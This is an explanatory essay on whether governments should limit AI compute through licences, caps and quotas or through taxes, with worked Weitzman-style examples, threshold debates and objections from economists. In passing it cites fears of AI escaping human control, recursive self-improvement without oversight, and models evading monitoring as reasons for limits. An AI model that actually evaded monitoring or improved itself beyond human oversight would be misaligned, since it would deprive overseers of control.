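# Licence Quotas or Taxes on AI Compute: How Voters and Legislatures Choose

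## Compute, and the licences, quotas and taxes proposed for it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A government that wants to restrain those developers can limit how much compute they use, through licences, caps or quotas, or make it more expensive, through taxes or fees. Economists have compared limits and taxes for decades, mostly as ways to reduce pollution. They ask which one an impartial planner would pick and which one a majority would vote for, and the answers can differ. No legislature is known to have voted on a compute quota and a compute tax side by side. Much of the evidence about voters and legislators therefore comes from environmental policy and disputes over data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, and it applies to compute only indirectly.

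### What compute is and why it attracts regulators

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step on a chip. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put the largest training runs at close to 10²⁷ FLOP and an average chatbot query at about 8 × 10¹⁴. Firms and officials also measure compute by the number of chips, the megawatts the chips draw, or the number of tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and providers bill for them.

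AI models use compute both when they are trained and when they are run. In training, a developer passes huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model each time somebody uses it is called inference. One query uses far less compute than a training run, but on Bornstein and Bedi's figures a service that answers 2.5 billion queries a day uses about as much compute in a year as the largest training run. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already took most of the world's AI compute. The share is probably lower at the few companies that train the most capable models. One estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* put it at 44% for OpenAI in 2025. Capability also depends on inference. AISI, the UK government's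 AI Security Institute, found that AI agents need more tokens to complete longer tasks.

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power in one place. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or dataset. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, few firms supply it. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all of the chips, and three companies make the high-speed memory. The paper cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million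 to the companies that own them. The rest belong to Chinese owners, smaller companies and owners nobody has identified.

Finding out what a chip computes, and not just who owns it, requires reports from the data centre or monitoring inside it. The users of compute are also less concentrated than its makers. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a charge on all AI compute would fall on many organisations that are not building frontier models.

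### The harms that a limit or a tax is meant to reduce

The usual case for intervention rests on externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) review the possible externalities of AI, three of which recur in proposals about compute.

The first harm is local. Data centres raise demand for electricity and water, and utilities may spread the cost of new capacity over all their customers. An Ohio utility told households to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of data centres. The second harm comes from job losses. Faivre and Cen count the spillovers as externalities, but not the replacement of a worker by software in itself. The spillovers they count are that governments lose payroll tax just as they have to spend more on unemployment support, and that displaced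 workers find other employers no longer want their skills. The third harm is catastrophic risk, both from loss of human control over AI systems and from deliberate misuse, such as building biological weapons. Developers gain from building more powerful models, while everyone, including future generations, shares the risk.

These harms come from different uses of compute. Concerns about catastrophic risk are mainly about training the most capable models, while job loss comes from running them, and both uses strain the power grid equally. Some of these harms are also easier to price than others. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that a tax should make those who cause a harm pay for it, and economists now set the ideal rate at the harm done by one more unit of the activity. A regulator could try to estimate that harm for one more megawatt of power demand in a particular county. For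 catastrophic risk, Faivre and Cen concede that both the probability and the expected harm are speculative.

### Limits on quantity

A quantity instrument fixes how much of an activity is allowed and leaves its price to adjust. Most existing compute rules instead use thresholds, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as decision rules under which officials compare some quantity with a set value and whoever exceeds it faces more scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10²⁶, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on extra duties and can then train as large a model as it likes.

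A compute licence goes further by requiring developers to get official permission to use compute above a set amount. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a scheme in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, and the threshold rises over time so that it catches only a few of them. This is a safety licence with no overall limit, so every firm that passes the checks may train. The paperwork may slow firms down, and critics fear that licensing would keep out new competitors or let incumbents capture the regulator. But because the licence is not a quota, arguments about how quotas create scarcity do not automatically apply to it.

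A cap sets the same upper limit for everyone. It can apply to each training run or to all the compute a firm uses in a year. Under a per-run cap, a firm may still carry out as many permitted runs as it can afford. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals for international agreements with hard caps per run between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, often with a lower threshold above which developers need a licence or must accept monitoring. A proportional cut instead reduces everyone's use by the same percentage. If two firms use 100 and 20 units of compute, a cap of 50 units halves the larger firm's use and leaves the smaller firm's unchanged, while a 50% cut leaves them with 50 and 10.

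A licence quota fixes the total amount of licensed compute and divides it among firms. The government can give the shares away or auction them, and in either case it can let firms trade them afterwards. If it gives them away, it needs a formula for dividing them. Under grandfathering, each firm receives a fraction of its past use, which rewards the firms that used the most. Under benchmarking, a firm's allowance depends on its output multiplied by an efficiency standard, so efficient firms have allowances left to sell.

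Bornstein and Bedi propose a system of this type, with free, tradable allowances that firms can save for later years. They measure the allowances in units of power and apply them only to inference, because they fear that a cap on training would damage research. The scheme therefore does not limit training, the activity that worries people concerned with catastrophic risk. It also sets no fixed ceiling on the total, because each firm's allowance grows with the number of FLOP it uses. The total therefore grows with the industry unless the regulator tightens the efficiency standard fast enough. Bornstein and Bedi criticise credit programmes, in which firms earn credits for staying below a baseline, for the same lack of a ceiling.

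A moratorium is a quota of zero. It can cover all frontier training or only runs above a certain size. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines the second kind, in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold but let people keep using existing models. Anthropic, the frontier firm that makes the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) discusses this statement alongside the company's preparations for a stock-market listing.

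All these limits depend on measuring compute correctly. Existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no regime with an independent technical means of checking them. No regime surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches duties to inference either, although a developer can reach frontier capability below a training threshold by building on existing models or by using more compute when the model runs. A licence that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, which took less than that to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures from the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan.

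One response is to cap something other than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Firms would not cross the limits until they could monitor their models better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that perplexity has its own measurement problem, because laboratories train on different data and split text into tokens differently. Kaplan's more serious objection is that developers can greatly improve a model after its initial training without changing its perplexity, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3.

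### Charges on compute

A price instrument, such as a tax, sets the cost of an activity and lets the amount adjust. Faivre and Cen sort taxes into seven classes: corporate income taxes, taxes on excess or windfall profits, consumption taxes, excise taxes on particular goods or activities, payroll taxes, taxes on capital and wealth, and environmental taxes. They match each class to a purpose. A tax meant to discourage a harm should fall as directly as possible on the harmful activity, whereas a tax meant to redistribute gains can fall on profits.

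Only some of the seven are compute taxes by that test. A compute tax is a charge per unit of compute, or on a proxy for it, and is normally an excise or a consumption tax. A windfall tax may take far more money from a frontier firm, but it does not make the next training run more expensive relative to the alternatives. The four main designs differ in who pays and in how firms can avoid the tax.

| What the tax is on | Who pays first | How officials measure it | How firms avoid it |
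|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | The developer or provider of the model | Developers' reports, data-centre records | Moving the work to a low-tax country; misreporting |
| Tokens | The seller of the AI service | Bills, checked against cloud providers' logs | Running their own copy of a model; under-reporting tokens |
| Electricity | The data-centre operator | Utility meters | Building or computing elsewhere |
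| Data-centre revenue | The operator, or customers through a sales tax on compute | Invoices | Owning a data centre, so that no sale takes place |

The first payer does not necessarily bear the cost. An operator that owes an electricity tax will try to charge developers more, and they will try to charge users more. Faivre and Cen do not see this as a defect in a corrective tax, because higher prices are one way it reduces the taxed activity.

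Electricity is the easiest of the four to measure, and a tax on it covers both training and inference, including work that firms do in their own buildings. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal for $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, under which a data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about $46 million. Bornstein and Bedi object that such a tax treats a site on clean power the same as one on coal and encourages operators to leave. Metering electricity also doesn't separate AI from other computing, which matters a good deal if the aim is to slow frontier training but little for protecting the grid.

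A tax on sales of data-centre compute also covers both training and inference, but it favours the largest firms, which can avoid the tax by owning their data centres. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing internal use as well. Internal use has no sale price, so it would have to be taxed per unit of compute, which again raises the problem of measuring compute.

Any of these taxes has to serve two conflicting aims, reducing AI use and raising revenue. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, a 2026 commentary for the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Gordon and Patel point out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises serious money probably does little to slow AI down. They add that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

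### The token tax against the FLOP tax

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) contains the most developed proposal for a charge on AI use. Its token tax is a surcharge at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a provider that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, not to businesses that buy AI as an input, and small AI companies would be exempt. The country where the customer lives would collect it, so a country without AI companies of its own would still receive revenue.

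Enforcement would run through the cloud companies that host the models. They would first try to verify token counts from the outside. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the system. The paper describes the first two steps as unsolved research problems and says that companies hosting their own models would escape this enforcement.

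They accept that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit. Their main argument against it is that the number of FLOP a model uses doesn't track how much human work it replaces. Suppose a developer halves the FLOP its model needs to write 1,000 tokens of code for a website. The code replaces the same amount of human work, but the FLOP tax falls by half, while the token tax, they argue, stays the same.

That is a good argument if the purpose is to replace revenue from taxes on labour. But a tax meant to restrain the use of compute should fall when a firm uses less of it. Whether using less compute also reduces the danger depends on how fast algorithms improve. The example also assumes a constant price per token. Irwin and colleagues define their tax as a percentage of the bill, so if competition forces the developer to pass on its savings, the token tax falls too. Squire Patton Boggs' *Will businesses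 be taxed for using AI?* notes that less efficient models produce far more tokens for the same task, so tokens are not a stable measure of work.

The larger problem, for anyone worried about frontier training, is that a token tax doesn't cover it. The tax applies when a customer uses a finished model, and a developer can train a new one without selling any tokens. It would discourage training only indirectly, by reducing the reward for it. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes, which would make sense for a government that wanted both to raise revenue and to restrain training.

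### The same amount of compute, with the money in different hands

A cap and a tax can have the same effect on compute. For example, a firm might buy compute in blocks costing $45 million each. The first block is worth $100 million to the firm, and each further block is worth $10 million less than the one before. With no policy, the firm buys six blocks, because a seventh would be worth only $40 million. The government wants it to use three.

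A tax of $30 million per block raises the cost of each block to $75 million. The third block is still worth buying, but the fourth is not, because it is worth only $70 million. A free licence for three blocks gets the same result by prohibiting the fourth.

| Policy | Blocks used | Firm's gain | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | $180 million | $0 |
| Tax of $30 million per block | 3 | $45 million | $90 million |
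| Free licence for three blocks | 3 | $135 million | $0 |
| Three licences sold at $30 million each | 3 | $45 million | $90 million |

The firm loses under every policy, but it loses $90 million less under the free licence than under the tax. That $90 million is the scarcity rent, the extra profit a licence holder earns because the total is limited. If the government sold the licences, the treasury would receive the rent. If the government gave them to a start-up that resold them to the firm at the same price, the start-up would keep the rent, and the firm would still use three blocks.

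Bornstein and Bedi's model of tradable allowances has the same structure. In its simplest version, a firm that pays *a* for each unit of compute uses 1/√*a* units, and once allowances trade at a price *b*, it uses 1/√(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 0.01 and *b* at 0.03, its use falls from 10 units to 5, just as it would under a tax of 0.03. The number of free allowances the firm received doesn't affect how much compute it uses, only whether it buys or sells allowances, and so how rich it ends up.

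A cap and a tax lead to the same compute use only if the government knows what compute is worth to the firm. If the government had guessed wrong in the first example and set the tax at $20 million, the firm would have used four blocks, while a licence for three would still have limited it to three.

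## When a limit on compute works better than a tax, and when it works worse

A government that restricts compute has to guess what the compute is worth to the firms that use it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman worked out whether a limit or a tax does less damage when the guess is wrong, and economists still start from his answer. It assumes an impartial planner who wants the largest total gain for society and does not mind who receives it. Weitzman remarked that economists tend to prefer prices and everybody else direct limits, and he saw no good general reason for either preference.

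### A planner who does not know the firms' costs

Suppose a planner wants an industry to use less compute. Firms give up their least valuable work first, so each further block of compute they cut loses them more than the last. Each block cut also prevents some harm, but usually less than the one before. The best cut is the point where the value of the work lost by cutting one more block would equal the value of the harm prevented. A planner who knew how both values change as the cut deepens could reach that point with either a limit or a tax.

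In practice, firms know their costs much better than the planner does. The planner has to set a single amount or price in advance and keep it until the next revision. A limit fixes the size of the cut but leaves its cost uncertain. Under a tax, firms keep cutting until another block would cost them more than the tax, so the planner knows the cost of the last block but can't be sure how much firms will cut in total.

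In a hypothetical example, the planner expects the best cut to be ten blocks, where the last block costs firms $20 million and prevents $20 million of harm. It can order a cut of ten blocks or set a tax of $20 million per block. Each further block costs firms $2 million more than the one before, but the actual cost of every block is equally likely to be $2 million above or below the planner's estimate. Taxed firms cut nine blocks if costs are higher than expected and eleven if they are lower, while firms under the limit cut ten either way.

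Neither a limit nor a tax achieves the ideal cut in compute, which changes when costs change. How much it changes depends on how quickly the benefit falls with each additional block of compute cut.

| Fall in benefit per block | Ideal cut (dear / cheap) | Cut under the tax | Cut under the limit | Average loss, tax | Average loss, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 9.33 / 10.67 | 9 / 11 | 10 / 10 | $0.17 million | $0.67 million |
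| $6 million | 9.75 / 10.25 | 9 / 11 | 10 / 10 | $2.25 million | $0.25 million |

With the slow fall in benefits the tax is better by 0.5, and with the fast fall it is worse by 2. Weitzman's formula gives the same figures directly:

advantage of a tax = (*s*² / 2*c*²) × (*c* − *b*)

Here *s*² is the variance of the error about costs (4 in the example), *c* is the slope of the marginal cost of cutting (2), and *b* is the slope of the marginal benefit (1 or 6). The formula is a gain minus a loss. A tax lets firms cut less when cutting is expensive and more when it is cheap, which saves them *s*²/(2*c*) on average, or $1 million. But these swings cause a loss to society, because the block that firms fail to cut in an expensive year would have prevented more harm than the extra block they cut in a cheap one. That loss averages *bs*²/(2*c*²), which is $0.5 million when the marginal benefit falls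 slowly (*b* = 1) and $3 million when it falls fast (*b* = 6).

Which instrument does better depends only on which curve is steeper, and the size of the error about costs only scales the difference. If *c* is very large, firms barely respond to the price and the two instruments do about equally well. If *c* is close to zero, a small error in the tax produces a huge error in the quantity. Weitzman concluded from this that a price can be a disastrous choice far more often than a quantity can. Uncertainty about how strongly firms respond to a price also favours the limit.

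The derivation assumes that the curves are straight lines and that errors about costs are fairly small. Errors about AI can be very large, so the formula is better for identifying what matters than for calculating the answer.

### How harm grows with compute

If each extra unit of compute does about as much harm as the one before, *b* is close to zero and a tax is the better instrument. The planner can set the tax equal to that harm and let firms find the right quantity. Lost payroll tax from displaced workers probably roughly fits this case, since the thousandth job lost costs the treasury about as much as the first. But an extra megawatt of electricity demand does modest harm while the local grid has spare capacity and much more once the grid is full, so a limit on new connections makes more sense near that point.

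Danger can also rise sharply past some level. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. In AI, danger might rise this way once models start to improve their own successors without much human help. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". If that process starts at a particular amount of compute, the first block above that amount does a great deal of harm, even though the last block below it did little. A planner who knew the amount would set a limit just below it.

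But nobody knows where the danger point is, and that weakens the argument for a limit. Suppose it lies somewhere between 100 and 200 blocks, with every position equally likely. Each extra block in that range then adds the same 1% chance of crossing it. Expected harm rises in a straight line, so *b* is zero, and the formula favours a tax on each block equal to one hundredth of the cost of the catastrophe. To justify a limit, the planner needs a fairly good idea of where the danger point is, or has to refuse to treat a 1% chance of catastrophe as one hundredth of a catastrophe, as many people would when the loss is irreversible. The right tax might also be so high that nobody would buy another block, in which case it would work just like a ban.

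Another reason to prefer a limit for frontier training applies even without a cliff. The basic formula assumes that surprises about costs are unrelated to surprises about benefits, but with frontier AI they are probably related. A breakthrough that makes each block of compute more valuable to a developer may also make the resulting model more dangerous. Under a tax, the developer would then use more compute just when more compute was most harmful. Weitzman shows that such a link lowers the advantage of a tax by *k*/*c*, where *k* is the covariance between the two surprises. In the example where the tax was ahead by 0.5, suppose surprises about the benefit also have a variance of 4, and their correlation with surprises about cost is one half. Then *k* is 2, the correction is 1, and the limit is ahead by 0.5. The link is much weaker for everyday inference, because a chatbot that becomes more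 popular is worth more to its owner without being more dangerous per query.

A tax also does better when many firms face unrelated cost surprises, because one firm's overshoot offsets another's shortfall and the total is steadier. Weitzman's extension to *n* similar firms multiplies *b* by *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*, where *r* is the correlation between the firms' costs. In the case where *b* was 6 and the limit won by 2, the tax wins by 0.85 if there are twenty firms with no correlation. With five firms and a correlation of 0.8, the limit still wins by about 1.5. Frontier firms look more like the five-firm example because they are few, they rent or buy similar chips, and new methods spread among them quickly. The twenty-firm example better fits the thousands of businesses that use compute for other things.

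Offsetting one firm's extra compute with a competitor's restraint helps only when harm depends on the total. The load on a power grid, for example, is the same whichever data centre draws the electricity. But the risk from a single very capable model may depend mostly on the size of the largest training run, which a competitor's restraint does not reduce.

A limit also has a measurement advantage over a tax at the frontier. Weitzman points out that prices are at a disadvantage when it is easier for officials to check whether somebody has passed a given level than to measure the exact amount. Checking that a developer has not carried out a giant training run is easier than metering every operation it performs.

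Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when several countries regulate a shared harm, each can still choose its instrument by applying the original rule to its own cost and benefit curves. This result assumes that the uncertainties in different countries are independent, which is doubtful for AI because a new algorithm changes costs everywhere at once. A country acting for itself counts only its own share of the harm. If the benefit slope for the whole world is 6 and one country bears a quarter of the harm, its own slope is 1.5. With a cost slope of 2, that country would choose a tax even though a world planner would choose a limit.

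### Tradable permits, with a ceiling and a floor on the price

A limit that gives each firm a fixed share of compute is wasteful, because one firm may have to cancel valuable work while another uses its share for something trivial. Letting firms trade permits fixes this, because the permits go to whoever will pay most for them. Bornstein and Bedi's allowances for inference can be traded in this way, but their scheme doesn't fix the total, so it lacks the main attraction of a limit, which is certainty about how much compute will be used.

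Letting developers trade permits can cause problems when it matters who cuts back. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* compares fixed quotas, tradable quotas and prices, and finds that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. When the benefit of each cut does not depend on the others, tradable quotas are never the best of the three. If every developer's largest training run carries its own separate chance of disaster, a cautious firm that sells a permit to a reckless one increases the danger. Saving permits for later is also a worry, because a developer could save them for several years and then use them on one enormous run. The paper supports saving permits for pollutants that build up over time, but the date of those emissions matters little.

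The economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a hybrid in 1976. The government issues a set number of tradable permits, sells extra ones whenever their price reaches a ceiling, and buys permits back whenever it falls to a floor. In the example where the benefit falls by $1 million per block, a pure limit that requires a ten-block cut leads to a permit price of $22 million when cutting is expensive and $18 million when it is cheap. With a ceiling of $20.67 million, firms in the expensive case buy extra permits until the cut shrinks to 9.33 blocks. With a floor of $19.33 million, firms in the cheap case sell permits back until the cut grows to 10.67 blocks. Both cuts match the ideal ones in the table. With more than two possible outcomes the match is only approximate, but a well-chosen hybrid never does worse than a pure tax or a pure limit, because a planner can turn it into a tax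 by setting the ceiling equal to the floor, or into a limit by moving them very far apart.

For inference, a price ceiling is a sensible protection against setting the cap much too low. It is a poor fit for frontier training if danger and value rise together, because the government would be selling extra permits just when compute was most dangerous. A price floor without a ceiling would then suit frontier training better. Hepburn (2006), in *Regulating by prices, quantities or both*, compares the options on efficiency and on the trade-off between credible commitment and flexibility. Firms want commitment because they plan data centres years ahead, while a regulator wants flexibility because the technology changes quickly.

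### Algorithmic progress

A limit and a tax both apply to the number of operations (FLOP), but developers keep getting more out of each operation. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 tests, and used it to estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, somewhat higher than earlier estimates. At that rate, a limit fixed in FLOP would allow about six times as much effective compute after a year, and a fixed tax per FLOP would fall to about a sixth of its original level per unit of effective compute.

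| Years after the start | Effective compute under a fixed cap | Fixed tax per unit of effective compute | Cap that would hold effective compute steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 6 times | 1/6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2 | 36 times | 1/36 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 | 216 times | 1/216 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

Better algorithms weaken a tax more than a cap, because a cap still fixes the number of operations. The firm in the earlier example used three blocks under a tax of $30 million per block. If better algorithms doubled the value of every block, it would buy seven. Without the tax it would buy eight, so the tax would reduce its purchases by only one block. A licence for three blocks would still limit the firm to three, though each would be more productive than before.

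A legislature could write the adjustment into the law by cutting the cap by five-sixths every year or raising the tax sixfold, but the law would then depend on a forecast. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the shrinking cap would unintentionally halve effective compute every year. If it improved faster than sixfold, the cap would still loosen. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) puts the rate between 16-fold and 60-fold for a slightly different quantity, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. A commenter on the post objected that the result depended heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weak algorithms, so any model that came next would look like a huge improvement. The objection seems right as a criticism of the number, but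 catch-up is still the quantity that matters for a licence threshold, because it determines how soon a smaller developer can build today's frontier model without needing a licence.

Firms know much more than regulators about the current rate. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A regulator with legal powers might see more, but it would still rely on the firms for information.

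The choice between a limit and a tax matters less if the government can revise either one often. Weitzman notes that it wouldn't matter at all if planners could adjust continually and firms responded at once. An agency can make revisions faster than a legislature, though he also saw more danger that an agency would give in to special interests.

A limit on compute may also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the growth of time horizons has to be proportional to the growth of compute. Slower growth in compute would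 then slow both algorithmic progress and the growth of time horizons. They assume that AI cannot improve itself in a runaway way through software alone, which is the possibility that worries people most. Still, the model suggests that a cap on all of a firm's compute would do more than a cap on each training run, which would not restrict small experiments.

### Where a licence threshold should sit

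A licence starting at 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed Claude models in 2026, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that such a threshold can miss capable models. Anthropic once described 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may catch more models from Anthropic than from most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

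According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models and would burden smaller developers. Both sides' numbers can be correct if one developer needs 10²⁷ FLOP for a frontier model and another needs less than 10²⁶. In that case, a threshold high enough to spare small firms will also spare an efficient large one. Lowering the threshold tenfold would help only briefly. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about fifteen months.

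A tax has no threshold for developers to stay below. But if the two developers' models were equally capable, the less efficient developer would pay more than ten times as much tax. The tax therefore rewards efficiency, which helps the power grid but does not reduce a danger that comes from the models' capability.

Anthropic's own models also support the earlier objection to perplexity limits, that developers can improve a model after its initial training (pretraining). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well. That stage may carry its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather base limits on a combination of what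 finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI is doing. A planner could still limit compute and use measures like these to decide when to tighten the limit.

### The efficiency case against a compute tax

The analysis so far rests on the assumption that cutting compute does some good. If it does none, the cut is pure waste. In the example of the $30 million tax, the three blocks the firm gives up would have been worth $25 million, $15 million and $5 million more than they cost. The tax therefore destroys $45 million of value, in addition to the revenue it transfers to the treasury. A $10 million tax would destroy $5 million and a $20 million tax $20 million, so the waste grows with the square of the rate. The $30 million tax is worth having only if the three blocks would have done at least $45 million of harm to other people.

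In Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues against taxing compute. He starts with Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's result that a government in need of revenue should tax what consumers finally buy and leave the inputs of production untaxed. Taxing an input makes firms produce less efficiently, which leaves the government less to redistribute. Compute is an input to many activities, such as drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood compare taxing it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Albrecht adds that data centres are capital, and that when investors can easily move their capital elsewhere, workers end up bearing a tax on it through lower wages.

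These are good arguments against using compute to raise general revenue, but they are much weaker against a corrective tax. Coal is an input too, and hardly any economist thinks that this makes a tax on its pollution inefficient. The disagreement is then about whether compute does harm that its users do not pay for, and how much. Albrecht replies that the spillovers could equally be good, because other firms learn from each advance and people invent uses for AI that its makers never get paid for. In that case the right policy would be a subsidy. He does not press the point, since he distrusts externality arguments in general and suspects that the chipmaker Nvidia already captures much of the gain from learning. His argument therefore leaves the question open and does not establish what his title claims.

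The same objection applies to quotas, because a licence for three blocks destroys the same $45 million. Albrecht himself describes a ban on data centres as an extreme tax on computing equipment. Anyone who opposes a compute tax because compute is harmless should oppose a binding compute quota just as strongly.

His practical objections do distinguish a tax from a licence. A tax requires a definition of taxable compute, and it is unclear whether that includes a chip rendering a video game or a phone correcting somebody's spelling. Every exemption then attracts lobbyists. A licence that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP avoids most of this because phones use far less compute than that. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax could start sooner than a new licensing system because firms already know how to file taxes and governments already know how to audit them. This argument is convincing for a tax on electricity,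 which is metered, but less so for a tax on FLOP.

Supporters of a compute tax mostly want to slow automation. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics whom Albrecht quotes, calls it a "sensible policy lever" for that purpose. Faivre and Cen point to a model by Falk and Tsoukalas in which a firm that replaces workers with AI saves their wages but ignores the sales that other firms lose when those workers spend less. A tax on automation would make the firm take that loss into account. This argument supports a tax on replacing workers more directly than a tax on compute, because much compute replaces no workers.

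Korinek takes the prospect of mass job loss seriously but doubts that a compute tax is the answer, because it "would raise a little bit of money". He and Lockwood are more sympathetic to taxing AI services when consumers buy them. Erik Brynjolfsson, another economist, points out that under the existing tax code, a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Correcting that would remove an artificial reason to automate, without requiring a new tax on compute.

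*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, disputes that there is a problem to solve. ITIF cites official projections that American productivity will grow by only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with rates that often passed 3% in the 1960s, and expects AI to help close the gap. It calculates that labour's share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. It also estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. The revenue calculation fairly answers the claim that the tax base is already eroding. It is weaker as a forecast, because supporters of the tax expect AI to make labour's share fall faster than it has in the past. The figures also don't address catastrophic risk, which can justify a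 restriction even if AI is very good for productivity.

Faivre and Cen give another reason for a tax, that it would raise money regulators need. Monitoring and auditing AI developers takes scarce expertise that governments struggle to pay for. A small charge on compute would waste little and could fund the inspectors that a licence system depends on.

The last objection is that compute will move abroad. Albrecht expects an American tax to push training to Canada or the Gulf states, and ITIF says firms are already looking at Brazil and Mexico as American opposition to data centres grows. If every block of compute cut at home reappeared abroad, local residents would gain but the global risk would stay the same. A quota has the same weakness unless it covers a company's training in every country.

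Losing the technological lead is a separate risk from data centres moving. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. It concludes that limits on American compute would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. China is short of chips. Each step up in capability also takes several times more compute than the last, so losing a large share of compute sets a developer back less than it might seem. If a step takes ten times more compute, for example, a developer that loses half its compute falls back by less than a third of a step.

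## How a majority sets the level of a cap, a proportional cut or a tax

Unlike Weitzman's planner, voters care who bears the cost of a policy. In *Regulation Versus Taxation* (2010; final version in the *Journal of Public Economics*, 2014), Alesina and Passarelli model what happens when a majority vote replaces the planner. Their main example is pollution, but they intend the model to cover any activity that bothers other people, such as noise, smoking or fast driving. They do not discuss AI.

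They compare a cap (which they call a "rule"), a proportional cut (a "quota") and a tax. Their "quota" is not a fixed total of licences. We assume for now that the instrument is settled and people vote only on how strict it should be.

### Types, costs and a shared harm

Each voter has a type, which is how much of the activity they would choose with no policy. Types run from 0 to 1. If the activity is using AI, a voter of type 0 never uses it and a voter of type 1 runs it all day.

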